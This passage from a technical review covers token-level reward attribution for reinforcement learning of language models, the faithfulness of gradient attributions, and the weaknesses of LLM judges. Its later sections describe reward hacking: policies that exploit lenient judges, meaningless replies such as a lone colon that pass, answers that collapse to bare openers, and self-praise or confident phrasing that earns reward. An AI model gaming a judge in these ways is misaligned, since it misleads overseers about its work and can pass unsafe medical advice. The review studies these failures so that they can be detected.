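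Pala and colleagues suggest that GRAIL is better at finding errors than at finding the steps that make a solution succeed. They didn't compare its weights with the positions of known errors, but *Cliff Tokens* (2026) offers a way to do this. It finds tokens in wrong solutions where the chance of success suddenly drops, by generating new continuations from different points in the text. In most of the comparable cases, restarting just before the first such token led to more correct solutions than restarting at the later point where success had become almost impossible. If GRAIL finds errors, its weights should be high at these tokens.

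The hand-set weights are a simpler possible explanation. In a wrong solution, the tokens of the final answer get five times the usual penalty, regardless of the gradient. In the example, that would mostly discourage writing "750" in the answer box. The effect may be small, because the policy is only copying a number it has just written and is probably almost certain of it. A run with a weight of 5 for the answer and 1 for everything else would show whether this explanation is right.

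### High weights at the start and the end

Averaged over many solutions, GRAIL's weights are highest in the first and last tenths of the reasoning and lower in between. According to Pala and colleagues, tokens at both ends get large gradients whatever they contain, because every later token can draw on the first tokens and the last tokens come right before the answer.

Many solutions start by restating the problem and end by repeating the result. In the example, the last "750" before the answer box would probably get a high weight. The "2,500" that caused the mistake is in the middle of the solution, where weights tend to be low.

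In the middle of the reasoning, the average weight is about 1 or slightly less for correct solutions and somewhat higher for wrong ones. Pala and colleagues take this as a sign that the gradient concentrates around errors. But these are averages over thousands of solutions, so the high weights in a given wrong solution could fall on the error or on the correct steps around it.

We could test how much position alone contributes by giving each token the average weight for its position and ignoring its own gradient. If a policy trained this way did as well as GRAIL's, the individual token gradients would be unnecessary. Subtracting the average weight at each position would be a simple way to remove the bias, but it would also take credit from opening sentences that do determine how the policy approaches a problem.

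GRAIL has no shuffled-weight control either, but one of its experiments is similar. Pala and colleagues computed the gradient at different depths of Qwen3-4B and applied the weights to all answers.

| Where GRAIL takes the gradient | Average score |
|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 58.15 |
| First hidden layer | 56.01 |
| Middle layer | 55.05 |
| Second-to-last layer | 53.41 |
| GRPO, for comparison | 55.20 |

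A gradient taken late in the network misses most of the routes by which an early token can affect the answer. The score falls steadily as the gradient is taken later, and ends up below GRPO's. If only the unevenness of the weights mattered, the depth should have made little difference. But these are single runs, and AIME 2024 alone accounts for about two of the 4.7 points between the first and last rows.

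### Mixed results in other researchers' hands

The rerun of OAR scored 55.75 on Qwen3-8B, below GRPO's 57.72, but beat GRPO by 2.2 points on Qwen3-4B. The loss on Qwen3-8B may come from a poorly chosen threshold, since OAR is so sensitive to it, from longer answers (up to 4,096 tokens, compared with 1,024 in the original experiments), or from chance. If the same method can gain two points on one policy and lose two on another, GRAIL's gain of 1.1 points on Qwen3-8B with all answers is well within the noise.

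Dong and colleagues tested a gradient method that differs from both OAR and GRAIL. It gives extra weight to the tokens with the largest gradients. Their comparison was careful because they varied only the choice of tokens.

| Average score | GRPO | Random tokens | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, answers up to 1K tokens | 37.1 | 37.2 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, up to 8K | 44.8 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
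| Qwen3-8B, up to 1K | 39.4 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, up to 8K | 50.3 | 50.9 | 49.5 |

Choosing tokens by gradient size and choosing them at random both average 43.1 over the four settings. Gradient size alone therefore seems to be a poor way to choose tokens.

Sensitive tokens may not deserve more weight. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) measures how much a token's own likelihood changes when the prompt also describes the solution as brilliant or terrible. The most sensitive tokens were mostly punctuation and words like "But" and "Therefore", while the likelihood of numbers hardly changed. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 53.7 when training lowered the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20% and then rescaled the weights as OAR does, compared with 49.0 under GRPO.

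This is a different kind of sensitivity from OAR's, so the results don't contradict each other. But He and colleagues also found that raising the same weights by up to 20% beat GRPO, though by less. If opposite changes to the weights can both beat GRPO, beating GRPO is weak evidence that a method has found the right tokens.

### Answers without an answer box

OAR and GRAIL both need a short final answer, but no single phrase in a reply to the original bicarbonate question shows how good the whole reply is. Li et al. and Dong et al. leave open-ended tasks to future work for this reason.

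If the policy reasons before it replies, we could treat the whole reply as the final answer, but the likelihood of a 400-token reply depends mostly on its wording. So a sentence in the reasoning that the policy later copies into the reply would get a high score even if that sentence recommended the wrong dose.

A reference answer would be a better target. *GeneralThinker* (2026) rewards reasoning that makes a reference answer more likely, and adjusts the advantage of each reasoning token by how well it fits that answer. It measures this fit without gradients, by comparing the token's likelihood when the prompt includes the reference answer with its likelihood under a reference policy.

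GRAIL could similarly use the gradient of the reference answer's likelihood, which would also help in mathematics. In the example, the target would be the correct answer, 780, instead of the policy's own 750, so a signed score could distinguish tokens that led towards the right answer from those that led away from it. But a medical question has many good answers, and reasoning that leads to a different good answer could make the reference answer less likely.

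A judge avoids this problem because its verdict on any reply is a short final answer. Grad2Reward uses the judge's "true" roughly as GRAIL uses the policy's "750", so it may have the same weaknesses. Tokens at the start and end of a reply could get larger scores because of their position. Grad2Reward also doesn't take logarithms of the scores before applying softmax, so if a few scores are far larger than the rest, as in GRAIL, those tokens could get nearly the whole reward.

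OAR's way of turning scores into weights would also work with a judge's gradients. GRAIL's most successful version is harder to adapt, because open-ended replies aren't simply right or wrong. Reweighting only the answers with a negative advantage instead would treat the same text differently in different groups. Answer A's advantage was +0.39 in one group and −0.58 in another, so it would be reweighted only in the second.

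The swap test is the easiest part to adapt. We could replace a token in a medical reply, let the policy finish it, and ask the judge again whether the reply meets the criterion. Ruan and colleagues needed half an hour on eight GPUs to test every token in 1,000 mathematics solutions of about 220 tokens each. Longer replies and the judge's verdicts would take more time, so the test is too slow to run at every training step. But a few hundred replies would be enough to check whether a judge's gradients identify the tokens that change its verdict.

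## When a gradient measures a token's real influence

An attribution is *faithful* if it matches how changing the token affects the judge's output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits this into two requirements. The scores must predict the effects of a stated kind of change, such as deleting words, to within a stated tolerance. The change must also produce inputs similar to those in the model's training data, because a judge's output on garbled text is a poor guide to its output on ordinary answers.

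A gradient measures how the judge's output responds to a very small change in one embedding, but deleting or replacing a word is a much larger change. The gradient matches the effect of that larger change only if the judge's output changes roughly linearly between the two texts. Of the five methods, only OAR came with a direct test of its scores, the token-swap test. For the others, we have to rely on theory and on tests of other models.

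### An answer that makes its point twice

Suppose an answer recommends 150 mEq in its first sentence and again in its summary, and either sentence alone would satisfy the judge. We can model this as $F = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where each $x$ is 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if not. At $(1, 1)$ the sum is 2, but $F$ stops rising once the sum reaches 1. Both slopes are therefore zero, and gradient × input gives neither sentence any credit, an effect called *saturation*.

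Integrated gradients starts from $(0, 0)$ and increases both inputs together. Each slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each sentence gets 0.5, and the two add up to the full change of 1.

This case is harder than RUDDER's fuel example, where removing the fuel revealed its value. Here, the result changes only when both sentences are deleted, so a test that deletes one sentence at a time would miss their influence and give each a zero, as the gradient does.

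Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients around two axioms. *Sensitivity* means that a feature gets a nonzero contribution if changing it alone from its reference value changes the output. *Implementation invariance* means that two networks that compute the same function get the same contributions. Plain gradients satisfy implementation invariance but not sensitivity.

Many methods satisfy both, so Sundararajan and colleagues added axioms to single out integrated gradients. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved corrected versions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

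### A confident judge flattens the rewards

Grad2Reward has a second saturation problem, which comes from its choice of output. Suppose the judge chooses only between "true" and "false", and let $m$ be its *margin*, the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false". The probability of "true" is then $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, and differentiating its logarithm gives

$$\nabla \log p = (1 - p)\, \nabla m$$

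As the judge becomes certain, $1 - p$ approaches zero, and so does every token's score. In the four-word example, the scores were 0.2, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.1. If those were computed at $p = 0.9$, the same margin gradients at $p = 0.999$ would give scores a hundred times smaller. The table shows the shares at a temperature of 1.

| Judge's probability of "true" | Give | 150 | mEq | slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
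| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 16.2% | 59.4% | 9.8% | 14.6% |
| 0.99 | 24.5% | 27.9% | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| 0.999 | 25.0% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 24.9% |

Grad2Reward would give every token an almost equal share of the reward when the judge's confidence is 0.999, but would give nearly all of it to one word at 0.5. The rewards are therefore most concentrated when the judge is least sure of its verdict, which is also when the verdict is most likely to be wrong if the judge's confidence tracks its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't report how confident their judges were, so we can't tell which row is closest to their training runs.

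A fixed temperature can't solve this, because the right value changes with $p$. To keep the shares in the second row, the temperature would have to fall from 1 to 0.01 as $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.999. A simpler solution is to take the gradient of the log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals $m$ for a two-way verdict. This only requires dividing each score by $1 - p$, and it works even if the judge can output other words. At any confidence, the scores in the example become 2, 15, −3 and 1, and a temperature of 10 gives the shares in the second row.

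*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the same factor of $1 - p$ for the related problem of finding which training examples influenced a prediction, and also recommends log-odds. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses log-odds to find which words in a prompt push a model towards rating a patient's risk as high instead of low, which is close to a judge's verdict.

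The logit of "true" alone would be a worse choice, because a token can raise it without making "true" any likelier. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Taking the difference between two logits cancels any such shared change.

The other four methods rescale their scores within each answer or step, which removes most of the effect of a common factor such as $1 - p$. A plot of the largest token share in each answer against the judge's probability would show whether Grad2Reward has this problem. If the shares flatten as the probability approaches 1, the judge's confidence determines how the reward is spread.

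### Words that matter only together

Suppose a criterion asks the answer to advise against the full dose, and the answer contains "do not give the full dose". Let $n$ be 1 if "not" is present and $v$ be 1 if "give the full dose" is present, and let the judge's log-odds be

$$F = 4nv - 3v$$

"Give the full dose" alone scores −3, the complete warning scores +1, and "not" alone scores 0.

| Method | "not" | "give the full dose" | Sum |
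|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Deleting one part at a time | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The complete warning raises the log-odds by only 1 over a blank. Gradient × input and single deletions count the interaction, $4nv$, twice, once for each part. Integrated gradients splits the interaction equally between the parts, so its scores add up to the correct total, but the phrase appears to hurt. The phrase actually helps when "not" is already in place and hurts only when it is missing, so no single number can describe both effects. The effect with "not" in place seems more useful for training, because the policy has already written "not" when it chooses the phrase.

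One can find such interactions by deleting two parts separately and then together. Here the separate effects add up to 5, but the joint effect is 1. In the repeated recommendation, the separate effects were both 0, but the joint effect was 1.

Criteria with several parts also create interactions. The judge accepts "shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the safer dose" only if the answer does both, which we can model as $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Suppose the steps are barely clear enough, with $x_1 = 1$, and the dose is very clear, with $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients then gives all the credit to the steps, because they limit the result. *Shapley values*, which average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added, give each part half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function and call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

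### Relevance propagation in a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which RUDDER tried with an LSTM, passes the output back through the network as relevance and keeps the total relevance the same at each layer. In a transformer, it needs a rule for attention, which multiplies the information at each position (the *value*) by a weight that also depends on the text. AttnLRP, published in 2024, splits the relevance equally between the value and the weight. An older version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values.

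AttnLRP takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input times a modified gradient, which needs one backward pass. Grad2Reward could therefore switch to it without much extra computation.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's rule breaks implementation invariance, meaning that two networks computing the same function can assign different relevance to the same inputs. The rule splits relevance in half at each multiplication. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, they receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. In both networks, setting any one of the numbers to zero removes the full 24, and integrated gradients gives 8 to each.

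You et al. also compared several methods' scores with the effects of actual deletions in BERT-base, a 12-layer model trained to classify sentiment. They masked one token at a time and correlated the resulting changes in the model's output with each method's scores. In a second test, they removed more and more tokens, once starting with the highest-scoring tokens and once with the lowest-scoring. A larger gap between the two results means that the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones.

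| Method | Correlation, short reviews | Correlation, long reviews | Gap, short reviews | Gap, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Masking one token at a time | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Integrated gradients did badly on both tests, despite the axioms it satisfies. On long reviews, both kinds of relevance propagation produced about twice the gap that single masking did. This may be because long reviews repeat their point, so no single word matters much, but a group of words does. A low correlation with single deletions is therefore not always a flaw.

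These results may not carry over to judges, which are much larger and process text differently. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer language models, found integrated gradients to be the most reliable gradient method it tested. You et al. didn't test gradient × embedding.

They blame much of AttnLRP's error on the softmax that computes attention weights. When its inputs are large but similar, the local slope can be uninformative even though removing one token would change a lot. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, who likewise consider saturated attention a major reason gradients fail in language models. GIM uses a higher softmax temperature only in the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same. Switching to log-odds wouldn't fix this kind of saturation, because it happens inside the network.

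Judges seem to depend on a few attention layers. *Beyond Scores* (2026) damaged summaries in ways that changed a model judge's rating, then traced the effect through two 32-layer judges. In one of them, Themis, attention in layers 13 to 15 carried the information from the damaged word to the position where the judge writes its rating. If attention is saturated in those layers, a word that changes the rating could still have a small gradient.

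### What the reference input stands for

Sundararajan and colleagues say that a good reference input should produce a neutral output and contain no information of its own. They recommend the zero vector for text. No real token has that embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms.

A judge's output on the reference input may not be neutral. A blank answer, for example, meets the criterion "does not recommend a harmful drug", so the judge may return "true" for both the blank and the real answer. The contributions should then add up to about zero, because the output barely changes, but Grad2Reward's softmax would still distribute the criterion's full points. Running the judge on the reference input before training would identify such criteria.

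The reference also affects what "removing" a token means. Wu and colleagues chose the padding token partly because it is a real entry in the reward model's vocabulary, and P2T's results changed by up to 3.5 points depending on the reference. Integrated gradients deals with saturation by taking gradients at points between two embeddings, which usually correspond to no token. The judge never saw these inputs in training, so using them conflicts with the second requirement for faithfulness.

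Gradient × embedding takes its gradient at the real text and measures how fast the output changes as the token's embedding gets longer or shorter without changing direction. A writer couldn't make this change either, because no token's embedding is that of "150" made 10% longer.

Llama and Qwen models also rescale each embedding to a standard size before the first layer processes it, which cancels the change in length. The change remains only in the unscaled copy that the model adds to the layer's output. The score therefore reflects how the verdict changes when the original embedding is given slightly more weight relative to what the layers add to it. This may be related to the effect of replacing "150" with "780", but it doesn't have to be.

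A simple check is to compute the scores with two plausible references and compare the rankings. If the top tokens change, at least one ranking is misleading.

### Scores that hardly depend on the judge

Some attribution methods produce nearly the same result whatever the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and checked whether the attributions changed. They also compared attributions from networks trained on shuffled labels with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

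Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights were randomized. For gradient × input, the correlation between the new and original signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The absolute values of the scores stayed similar, though, because the input largely determines the size of the product.

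This is a concern for P2T, OAR and GRAIL, which all discard the sign. A token with a long embedding vector could get a high score from almost any judge. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation also passed the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the test's result depends on the data as well as the method.

An easier version, when there is a rubric, is to score the same answer against two unrelated criteria, such as the right dose and the risk of overcorrection. If the same tokens rank highest both times, the scores probably reflect the text, or positions in it, more than the criteria. GRAIL gives high weights to the start and end of a solution, which is one example of such a pattern.

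### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that better axioms won't solve the problem. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns add up to the total change in output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the contribution it would get from its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

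Suppose we want to know from such a method's results whether increasing an input would raise or lower the output. *Sensitivity* now has its statistical meaning, the chance of detecting an effect that is there, and *specificity* is the chance of correctly reporting that it isn't. The theorem states that, in the worst case over a rich class of models,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

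A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for both.

An example with one input shows why. The functions $f(x) = x$ and $h(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both go from 0 at the reference, $x = 0$, to 1 at the real input, $x = 1$. By completeness, the input's contribution is 1 in both cases. But a small increase beyond $x = 1$ raises $f$ and lowers $h$, so the total change between the two points doesn't determine how the function behaves near the real input.

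The gradient distinguishes the two functions, since their slopes at $x = 1$ are 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always works for sufficiently small changes. For removing the input, the correct answer is 1 for both functions, but gradient × input gives −1 for the second. Replacing a token is usually neither a tiny change nor a move to the reference, so neither method is guaranteed to work.

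A worst case might be rare in practice, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the three image datasets.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. For continuous inputs this can take many runs: about 20,000 to reach a sensitivity of 90% in one of their examples with ten features. Text is easier because a reply has a limited number of words or sentences to delete.

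*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a computer-checked proof about features that usually occur together, as "mEq" and "bicarbonate" might. Two equally accurate judges may rely on different features. Faithful rankings for the two judges will then differ, so stable rankings across judges aren't necessarily evidence of faithfulness.

### How gradients do on large language models

In *ICE*, the most useful recent test, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) evaluated seven language models on four classification tasks. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The *win rate* is the percentage of random sets that the high-scoring tokens beat, so 50% is chance. The table gives gradient attribution's win rates for four of the models.

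| Task | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, short texts | 56.0 | 42.4 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| Sentiment, long texts | 42.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 91.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 29.5 | 83.7 | 97.2 | 53.9 |
| News topic | 48.7 | 44.2 | 42.2 | 55.1 |

Across all seven models, choosing tokens by gradient did worse than choosing them at random in 14 of 28 cases. It often selected words like "a" at the start of a sentence instead of "gorgeous". The third task is the most like a judge's because it also compares two texts. Win rates on that task ranged from 29.5% to 97.2%, so a good result with one judge doesn't guarantee a good result with another.

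The result also depends on how one removes the other tokens. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test, replacing those tokens with words from other texts instead of deleting them. For Llama 3.2 on the third task, the gradient's win rate stayed at about 83%, while the win rate of scores based on attention weights fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. A high win rate under both methods of removal is much better evidence than a high win rate under only one.

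Comparing against the removal of random sets matters because removing almost anything damages a prediction. In 120 tests on individual steps of models' written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty compared their method with ERASER, an older method that doesn't use random sets. The two disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of those only ERASER gave a positive result.

Looking at highlighted words cannot replace such tests. Basu and Chakraborty checked three models and found no relation between the win rate and how well the chosen tokens matched the words people had marked. Sensible-looking highlights, which papers on token rewards often print as examples, are therefore weak evidence.

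An ordinary gradient also misses influence that passes through reasoning the model writes before its final output. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces CAGE, which follows that influence too. On two question-answering datasets with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, CAGE beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics, the average improvement was 16%. A developer who wanted a judge to reason before giving its verdict would need something like CAGE.

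### Tokens or sentences

Sentences may be a better unit than tokens. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gave one model an explanation of another model's answer and asked it to predict that model's answers to altered questions. Of the explanations based on attribution, the most influential sentence improved the predictions most, more than a combination of sentences and single words did.

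Adding up token scores doesn't necessarily give a good sentence score. In "do not give the full dose", the gradient × input scores add up to 5, but deleting the whole sentence changes the log-odds by 1. Deleting the sentence measures the tokens' joint effect, including any interactions between them. But all the tokens then get the same credit, even if a single number made the sentence right or wrong.

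### A check to run before training

A developer can test a judge's gradients on a sample of answers before starting training. The following procedure adapts Basu and Chakraborty's test to a rubric.

1. Choose about 200 pairs of an answer and a criterion that the judge marked "true", including both confident and doubtful verdicts. Use the same judge, prompt and reference input as in training.
2. Divide each answer into sentences or clauses, and add up the token scores in each. Select the span with the highest score and the one with the lowest.
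3. Choose 20 random spans of the same length from the same answer. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows why length matters. A method can appear more faithful just because its test leaves more of the text in place.
4. Delete each span in turn and run the judge again. Then restore it and replace it with text of similar length from an answer to another question.
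5. Record the change in the judge's log-odds. If the probability of "true" falls from 0.999 to 0.98, the change looks negligible, but the log-odds fall from 6.9 to 3.9.
6. Calculate how often removing the high-scoring span lowers the log-odds more than removing a random one. Removing the low-scoring span should lower them less than a random one does, or raise them if its score is negative.

With 200 pairs, the average win rate varies by about 2 points by chance. Basu and Chakraborty treat 50 to 55% as close to random and anything above 60% as faithful. The result should hold for both deletion and replacement, and for both confident and doubtful verdicts.

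If removing the high-scoring span changes little, the next step is to remove the two or three highest-scoring spans together, in case the answer repeats itself. A simple rule, such as always choosing the first sentence or the one with the most numbers, is also worth testing, because the backward passes add nothing if the rule does as well as the gradient.

The whole check takes about 9,000 judge runs, roughly as many as five Grad2Reward training steps with seven criteria per question.

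## What the rewards inherit from the judge

A faithful attribution identifies the words that influenced the judge. If the judge accepted an answer for a bad reason, a faithful attribution rewards the words that gave the judge that reason.

Suppose a criterion asks for about 150 mEq over four hours, and an answer reads "This is the established protocol. Give 780 mEq over four hours." The judge's log-odds of "true" are −2 for a blank answer. The dosing sentence adds 1, because it names a dose and the right number of hours, and the confident opening adds 3. The total is +2, so the answer passes. Deleting the opening would lower the log-odds to −1 and reverse the verdict, as the attribution predicts.

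If Grad2Reward applied its softmax to these contributions at a temperature of 1, it would give the opening 88% of the reward. The table compares this answer with a failing answer that gives the same dose after a neutral opening. Each sentence counts as one token.

| Advantage | Confident opening | Its dose | Neutral opening | Its dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Grad2Reward | +1.72 | −0.38 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

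GRPO also encourages the confident opening, but Grad2Reward does so more strongly. If the phrase came after the dose, its advantage under Grad2Reward would be only +0.87. Deleting words and running the judge again can't reveal the problem, because that only compares the judge's scores with each other. To reveal it, a doctor would have to assess whether the answer is any worse without the phrase.

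### Judges that pass too much

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. The judges checked Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. The table gives errors as a percentage of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medical, wrongly passed | Medical, wrongly failed | Science, wrongly passed | Science, wrongly failed |
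|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All four judges were more often too lenient than too strict. This matters for Grad2Reward because it takes gradients only for "true" verdicts. A wrong "true" therefore creates token rewards for whatever led the judge to that verdict, whereas a wrong "false" lowers the answer's score. At least 37% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's "true" verdicts on medical answers were wrong by the panel's standard.

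Zhang and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B as their main test grader, so their scores may be too generous. However, their grader checked one criterion at a time, which is easier than checking a whole rubric at once, as Mahmoud and colleagues' judges did.

The panel is imperfect too, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, looks less bad when measured against medical experts instead. On a 100-point scale of agreement with the experts' pass or fail labels (macro-F1), the panel's members scored about 80 and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.

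Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 undeserved passes from their training runs by cause. In 36% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited the answer with something it had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. Accepting a partly met criterion may do little harm under Grad2Reward. If the criterion is "shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the safer dose" and the judge passes an answer because of the steps alone, the reward goes mostly to the steps, which are correct. Accepting a different claim is worse, because the reward then goes to the wrong claim.

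Small judges make many mistakes even with time to reason. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on one instruction-following criterion at a time, where guessing would score 50%. On the easier part of the test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.8% and Qwen2.5-7B 65.2%. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easier part but only 56.0% on the harder part. Both parts leave out criteria on which four strong judges immediately agreed, so accuracy on ordinary rubrics should be higher. Still, Llama-3.1-8B was one of the policies that Zhang and colleagues trained with a copy of itself as the judge.

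### When a colon passes

Some judges accept answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a meaningless reply, and asked whether the reply matched the reference. The table gives the percentage of meaningless replies that passed on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Reply | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4o | Claude 4 |
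|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ":" | 15.7 | 49.2 | 64.4 | 77.2 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| "Thought process:" | 11.7 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 28.9 | 0.5 |

A larger judge isn't necessarily safer, since Qwen2.5-72B did much worse than Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers discovered the weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had learned to write only openers such as "Solution", and its answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens.

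Attribution does not prevent this, because when a reply is a single colon, that token gets the whole reward. Retraining the judge helps. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentences of 20,000 solutions, labelled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges almost never accepted the meaningless replies.

### What policies learn from a weak judge

*Reward hacking* means raising the score without doing the task better. To measure it, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and rubric rewards. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to pass and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

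With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of undeserved passes rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in undeserved passes.

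*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini judged the training answers, and it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on other questions. On difficult medical questions, the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell 21.5 points from its peak.

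One remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single criterion always counts toward the reward. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The science scores still declined after peaking, but less steeply.

### Length and style

A better judge doesn't prevent hacking if the rubric leaves out things that matter. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without the rubric.

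The trained policy's answers were 2.8 times as long. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, which encourages longer answers. Even a perfect attribution can't penalise a false sentence that no criterion covers.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases to study preferences for style. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer: certain words, a certain layout, a blessing, or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. Its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus, but rose to 47.4 after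 training without a bonus.

The policy began exploiting a bias in the judge sooner when good answers already tended to have the favoured feature. On an instruction-following dataset, hacking began at step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers. It began at step 478 for self-praise, which was much less common in them. The policy might easily discover a phrase like "this is the established protocol", because careful answers also contain such phrases.

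### Why summing step rewards invites hacking

Rewarding parts of an answer can create new forms of reward hacking. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies this in mathematics with a process reward model. The usual return adds up the rewards of all later steps, so a policy can increase it by writing more steps that score well.

Suppose a solution has four steps with rewards of 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.2, and the third step contains the mistake. The table shows the usual return and the return used in the PURE method.

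| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Sum of this and later rewards | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| PURE's return | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

Adding three opening steps worth 0.9 each would raise the first sum from 1.2 to 3.9 without fixing the mistake. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the PRM gave high scores to steps that planned the solution and low scores to the incorrect steps that carried it out. Training on the sum therefore produced a policy that planned but never solved the problem.

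PURE uses the lowest reward instead. If $w$ is the worst step, the return is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Adding more good steps can't raise the minimum reward, and one bad step is enough to invalidate a proof. In practice, PURE multiplies each reward by a softmax weight that is largest for the lowest reward, then adds up the results as usual.

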